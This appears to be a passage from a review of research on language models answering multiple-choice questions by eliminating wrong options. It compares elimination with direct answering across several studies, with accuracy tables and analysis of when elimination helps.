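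Models may also rank options without recognising that the lower ones are wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on knowledge questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every order of the options. They then turned each option into a separate true/false question. In another test, they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", making that the right answer. The table gives MMLU results for four of the seven models, without examples in the prompt.

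| Model | Accepted correct options | Rejected incorrect options | Chose "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

LLaMA 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong options on questions it had answered correctly regardless of option order. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may choose the best option while still treating others as partly correct. They also let models select several options on questions the models had originally got wrong. The selections included the correct option in 79% to 94% of cases, which suggests that the models had often rated it plausible but ranked another option higher.

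A general tendency to say "yes" would produce much the same true/false results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The study's confidence figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they include only wrong options that the model accepted, not those it confidently rejected. Average confidence in the accepted wrong options was 84% to 99% of that in correct ones.

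A model that ranks options well could do the two-option elimination task by picking the lower-ranked one, even if it rates both as partly correct. It would struggle only if it evaluated each option separately, found both acceptable and had no basis for choosing. The elimination rationales encourage separate evaluation by discussing one option alone. The least-incorrect explanation therefore fits the results with chain-of-thought better than those without it.

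### Internal states for supporting and eliminating options

Gao and colleagues tested whether two models process a question differently when asked for the incorrect options rather than the correct one. They added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt and recorded the model's internal activations at that point. The activations for the two tasks were mixed in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate in the late ones. This separation alone is not surprising, because the two prompts contain different instructions.

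The researchers then swapped the middle-layer activations between the two versions of each question while leaving the text unchanged. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points in every combination of model, dataset and task. The models also became more consistent across the two tasks. Of the questions a model got right in at least one task, it got 73% to 79% right in both before the swap and 77% to 82% after it. When the researchers replaced the activations with zeros or random values, the models' responses changed much more and became less stable.

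The swapped activations more likely carry information about the decision than the instruction itself. If they had carried the instruction, a model asked for the correct options should have started listing the incorrect ones, and its accuracy would have collapsed. The two prompts seem to bring out partly different information about the same question, and combining it helps a little. This could explain why answers differ between the tasks, but not why elimination is worse, since swapping improved both.

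Elimination was hardly worse than direct answer in these models. Before the swap, GLM-4-9B scored higher on MMLU with elimination (68.7%) than with direct answer (66.5%). In the other three comparisons, elimination was behind by at most 2.8 points. The models had to identify all the incorrect options in a four-option question. They could do this by finding the right answer and listing the rest, and they saw no sample rationales that might have made them less likely to do so. But both models were also newer than LLaMA-2 and Falcon, and at least Qwen had been instruction-tuned, so the easier method may not be the only reason for the small gap.

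## Elimination on questions with many options and in newer models

A question with two options requires only one elimination. Most multiple-choice tests offer four or five options, so anyone working by elimination has to reject several in a row without rejecting the right one. Balepur and colleagues tested whether errors build up over these eliminations by giving LLaMA-2 the CommonsenseQA and ARC questions with all of their original options.

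### Eliminating several times in a row

The model picked an option as incorrect, the researchers removed it, and the model picked another from the shorter list, until one option was left. Each request was a new prompt with no record of the options already removed. At every stage, the researchers also ran the direct-answer prompt on the remaining options to measure how well the model would do if elimination stopped there.

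All three sizes of LLaMA-2 became less accurate as they eliminated more options, on both datasets, with and without chain-of-thought. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 70B on CommonsenseQA without chain-of-thought.

| Options left | Right answer still among them | Model picks it when it is there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 94.2% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
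| 3 | 90.2% | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 89.6% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 63.6% | n/a | 63.6% |

Overall accuracy is the product of the two columns before it. After three eliminations, the right answer is still available in 78.8% of questions, and the model picks it from the last two options in 89.6% of those, so its overall accuracy is 70.6%. That is almost 11 points lower than when it chooses from all five options at once.

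The survival figures must be cumulative, although the paper's caption describes them as conditional on the right answer still being present before each elimination. If 90.2% were the survival rate for the second elimination alone, overall accuracy with three options left would be 0.942 × 0.902 × 0.863, or 73.3%, but the paper reports 77.8%. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the survival rate for each step: 94.2%, 95.8%, 87.4% and 80.7%. Random elimination would keep the right answer 80%, 75%, 67% and 50% of the time, so the model beat chance at every step. It was most likely to eliminate the right answer in the last two steps, when fewer wrong options were left.

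With five options, the model scored 94.2% on elimination and 81.4% on direct answer, but random guessing would score 80% on elimination and only 20% on direct answer. The model covered 71% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on elimination and 77% on direct answer.

The smaller models did far worse. Without chain-of-thought, LLaMA-2 13B eliminated the right answer first in 54.4% of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 20% for random picks. The right answer remained after four eliminations in only 5.6% of questions. Chain-of-thought raised this to 21.0%, about the same as guessing.

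### When elimination pays

Let *d* be the model's accuracy when it answers from the full list, *s* the share of questions in which the right answer survives elimination, and *c* the accuracy of the final choice on those questions. Elimination improves the result only if

*s* × *c* > *d*, or equivalently *s* > *d* / *c*.

For LLaMA-2 70B, stopping at two options would have improved accuracy only if the survival rate had exceeded 0.814 / 0.896, or 90.8%. The actual rate was 78.8%. Because *c* cannot exceed 1, the survival rate must always be higher than direct-answer accuracy for elimination to help. Here it was lower, so even a perfect final choice would not have made up the loss. A model that already answers well from the full list must therefore be extremely reliable at elimination to gain anything.

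The rise in *c* from 81.4% to 89.6% also overstates how much shorter lists help. The questions whose right answer remains after elimination are probably easier than average, so the model would have answered a larger share of them correctly from the full list too.

Eliminating the right answer does harm only on questions that the model would otherwise have got right. LLaMA-2 70B eliminated the right answer in 21.2% of the questions but gave a wrong direct answer in only 18.6%. So in at least 2.6% of the questions, it eliminated an option that it had chosen as correct from the same list of five. This is the same contradiction as on two-option questions, except that the elimination took several steps.

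### Discarding options by their scores

Score-based elimination avoids this mistake. In Ma and Du's version, the model scores each option by the probability it assigns to that option being the answer. The method then masks every option that scores below the average, and the model scores the rest again and picks the highest-scoring one.

With two options, the average lies between the two scores, so the method keeps the more probable option and always matches the direct answer. Balepur and colleagues left score-based methods out of their comparison because this guaranteed agreement would have provided no evidence about reasoning.

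Part of the guarantee carries over to longer lists. The highest score in a list is never below the average, so the model's first choice is never eliminated. When the direct answer is right, it stays in the list, so *s* cannot fall below *d*. The method can still lose accuracy in the second round if the model switches away from a right answer once the list is shorter.

Ma and Du's results suggest that the second round helps on some tasks and hurts on others. They tested FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 100 questions per task. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 53.6% on a test of logical deduction, but only from 87.2% to 89.2% on CommonsenseQA, a difference that could easily be chance. On eight further tasks, accuracy rose by 7 to 19 points on the four that tested logic and fell by 2 to 6 points on the four that tested commonsense or social reasoning. On a task about combining concepts,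 the second round raised accuracy by 12 points with FLAN-T5-XL but lowered it by 13 when GPT-3.5 made the final choice instead.

*Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* reports more consistent gains. Its method scores the option letters, removes the low-scoring options completely and re-letters the rest. To correct for models favouring certain letters, it also divides each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter. The figures below are averages over six open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, which answered 1,000 questions per dataset without chain-of-thought. Both columns include the letter correction.

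| Dataset | Options | Direct answer | After removing below-average options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timedial (times and durations in dialogues) | 3 | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Abstract Narrative Understanding (matching stories to proverbs) | 10 | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 46.3% | 48.9% |

The gain was smallest with three options, where there are only two wrong answers to eliminate. Without the correction for letter bias, elimination lowered Qwen2.5-14B's arithmetic accuracy from 74.2% to 65.1%. When the researchers moved every right answer to A, uncorrected elimination raised accuracy from 92.9% to 98.9%, so it had mostly been strengthening the model's bias toward particular letters.

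### Asking for the wrong option on longer lists

Zhu and colleagues also tried eliminating options by asking the model which were incorrect. They changed the label at the end of the prompt from "Answer:" to "Incorrect Option:" and read the probabilities of the option letters, so they did not have to interpret text written by the model. In one version, they removed every option with an above-average probability of being incorrect. In the other, they removed the option most likely to be incorrect, asked again, and continued until one option was left.

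| Model and dataset | Direct answer | Removing several at once | Removing one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, arithmetic | 79.0% | 64.7% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 64.4% | 46.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 33.6% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 43.0% | 26.5% | 12.3% |

On MMLU-Pro, Gemma scored only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing when it eliminated options one by one. Even infrequent errors at each step can produce results like these. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so they require six eliminations. A model that kept the right answer 86% of the time at each step would score about 41%, close to Qwen's result.

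An unclear task is a more likely explanation for the arithmetic results than a lack of knowledge. In one sample prompt, the question is 7741 times 3149 and the options include "house" and "Banana", which a model can rule out without multiplying. The prompt contained no examples and no instruction apart from the label, and Gemma at least was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore confirms that asking for wrong options was a bad way to use these models, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could have identified wrong options if the task had been clearer.

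### Prompts that narrow the list

Some researchers report gains from newer methods that combine elimination with chain-of-thought. For example, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exclusion of Thought* that distractors draw a model's attention and make it waver between right and wrong options. Their method steers the model away from the wrong options and records what it has excluded, which also gives users some account of why the alternatives failed.

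A later comparison was less favourable to Exclusion of Thought. In *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the method as repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring option until the leading one is far enough ahead. In their tests on seven benchmarks, it averaged 71.9% accuracy on Olmo-2-7B and 76.1% on Olmo-2-13B, while ordinary chain-of-thought averaged 75.4% and 78.8%. The two methods were level on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers have a rival method and may not have found the best settings for Exclusion of Thought.

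Their own method has three stages:

1. The model answers the question with chain-of-thought.
2. The researchers replace the chosen option with "none of the options" and ask again. If the model picks the replacement, its first answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the model chooses between its two picks.

One of their examples asks what a cactus stem stores. Olmo-2-7B first answered "liquid". When that option was removed, it should have chosen "none of the options", but it picked "spines", explaining that "spines are stored on the cactus stem for protection". Offered both "liquid" and "spines", it went back to "liquid" and explained that spines are not a substance a stem can store. So the model gave a good reason for rejecting "spines" when the right answer was available, even though it had just defended "spines" when that answer was missing.

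The condition under which elimination helps also explains this method's gains. On OpenBookQA, Olmo-2-7B's two picks included the right answer in 92.4% of questions, and the model chose it in about 91% of those, for a final accuracy of 84.2%. With *d* at 80.8%, elimination would help only if the two picks included the right answer in more than 88.7% of questions, which they did. On Social IQa, which has only three options, accuracy barely moved (70.4% to 70.9%). Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose from 75.4% to 77.4%, with about 2.2 times as many generated tokens. Allowing the model a third pick lowered accuracy on most of the benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

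### Rejecting options in questions about images

Explicitly rejecting options lowered models' accuracy in an experiment with images. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and tend to choose longer options. Each question asked which of four descriptions fitted a photograph, for example of a bird or a dog. The researchers told two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, to reject three options, and counted the remaining one as the answer. They hoped this would make the models attend more closely to the photograph.

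Accuracy fell in 29 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and option format. When all four options were about equally long, accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 points for Qwen and 3.9 for InternVL. All three increases came from Qwen on questions where the right answer was shorter than the distractors. The researchers found that the models' reasons for rejecting an option usually sounded plausible but often had no consistent basis in the image or the text.

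Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that rejection reinforces the preference for long options. Their figures support this for InternVL, whose accuracy gap between questions with long and short right answers widened in three of four comparisons. For Qwen, the gap narrowed in all four. On bird questions without species names, it shrank from 66.8 to 50.4 points, mainly because Qwen did worse when the right answer was long, which also lowered its overall accuracy.

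Inclusion-of-Thoughts and the image experiment both use elimination, but they require different judgements. In Inclusion-of-Thoughts, the model only picks the option it judges correct, and the options it never picks drop out. Its first answer is always in the final pair. In the image experiment, the model has to identify the wrong options, and it can reject the one it would have chosen as correct. It also doesn't make a final choice from a shorter list, which is the step where the other methods make their gains. Rejecting three options out of four is logically the same as selecting the fourth, so the best result one could reasonably expect was no change.

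The judgement the model has to make is probably only part of the explanation. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used text questions and different models, and fine distinctions between bird species may be harder to put into words than facts about cacti. The two text models in *StateSwap* also had to name all the incorrect options, and did so almost as accurately as they picked the correct ones. Exclusion of Thought also shows that eliminating options by score can fail. If the model rescores the list after each removal, its top-ranked option can change, and an answer that was safe in the first round may be eliminated in the third.

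### Reasoning models that eliminate without being told to

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, examines what models do when they can choose their own approach. It gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, questions from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level benchmark. The models saw the whole question in one condition and only the options in the other, a choices-only test whose prompt told them to use "any strategy necessary". All 12 scored well above chance on this test, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options.

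To find out how models answer without seeing the question, the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, from three of the models on ARC. They labelled the strategies in each trace. A second author independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies, one of which was discarding inaccurate options. In one trace, the model rejected a set of food chains because spiders eat insects, not grass, and rabbits eat plants, not mice. The other strategies were recalling facts, spotting patterns among the options, guessing the missing question, and relying on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. The models also used elimination when they could see the question.

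Without a question, though, a model can only reject options that are false or odd in themselves. It cannot reject a true statement for failing to answer the question, which is the usual reason a distractor is wrong. In one test of whether the traces were informative, the researchers rewrote right answers as false statements. Given four claims about tectonic plates, a model rejected three, including the claim that the plates are in space. It chose the claim that they consist of oceanic lithosphere as the best of the four, though it noted that this was incomplete.

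Elimination did not significantly predict whether the model answered correctly. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.3 times as high in traces that used it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 1.9, which is compatible with a slight disadvantage or a large benefit. On MMLU, the estimate was closer to no effect. The labels record whether a trace discards options, not whether it discards the right ones, so they show that these models use elimination but not how accurately. A written trace may also leave out part of what determined the answer. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", although GPT-5 correctly identified the model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time.

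Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue for reforming multiple-choice tests and favour formats in which models construct and explain their answers. The elimination results are one reason to want such formats. An ordinary score counts only the letter a model picks, so LLaMA-2 70B would have received full credit on questions where it could not reliably identify the wrong option.

Rudinger and colleagues were unable to test GPT-4, so they left open whether the gap persists in stronger models. They wrote that a smaller gap for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 would support the idea that more capable models are better at elimination. The later experiments described here cannot settle the question, because they changed the number of options, the prompts or the type of question, and those that measured accuracy at rejecting options used fairly small open models. Answering it directly would require giving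 a current model the same two-option questions with both prompts, and running each prompt twice to distinguish contradictions from random variation.
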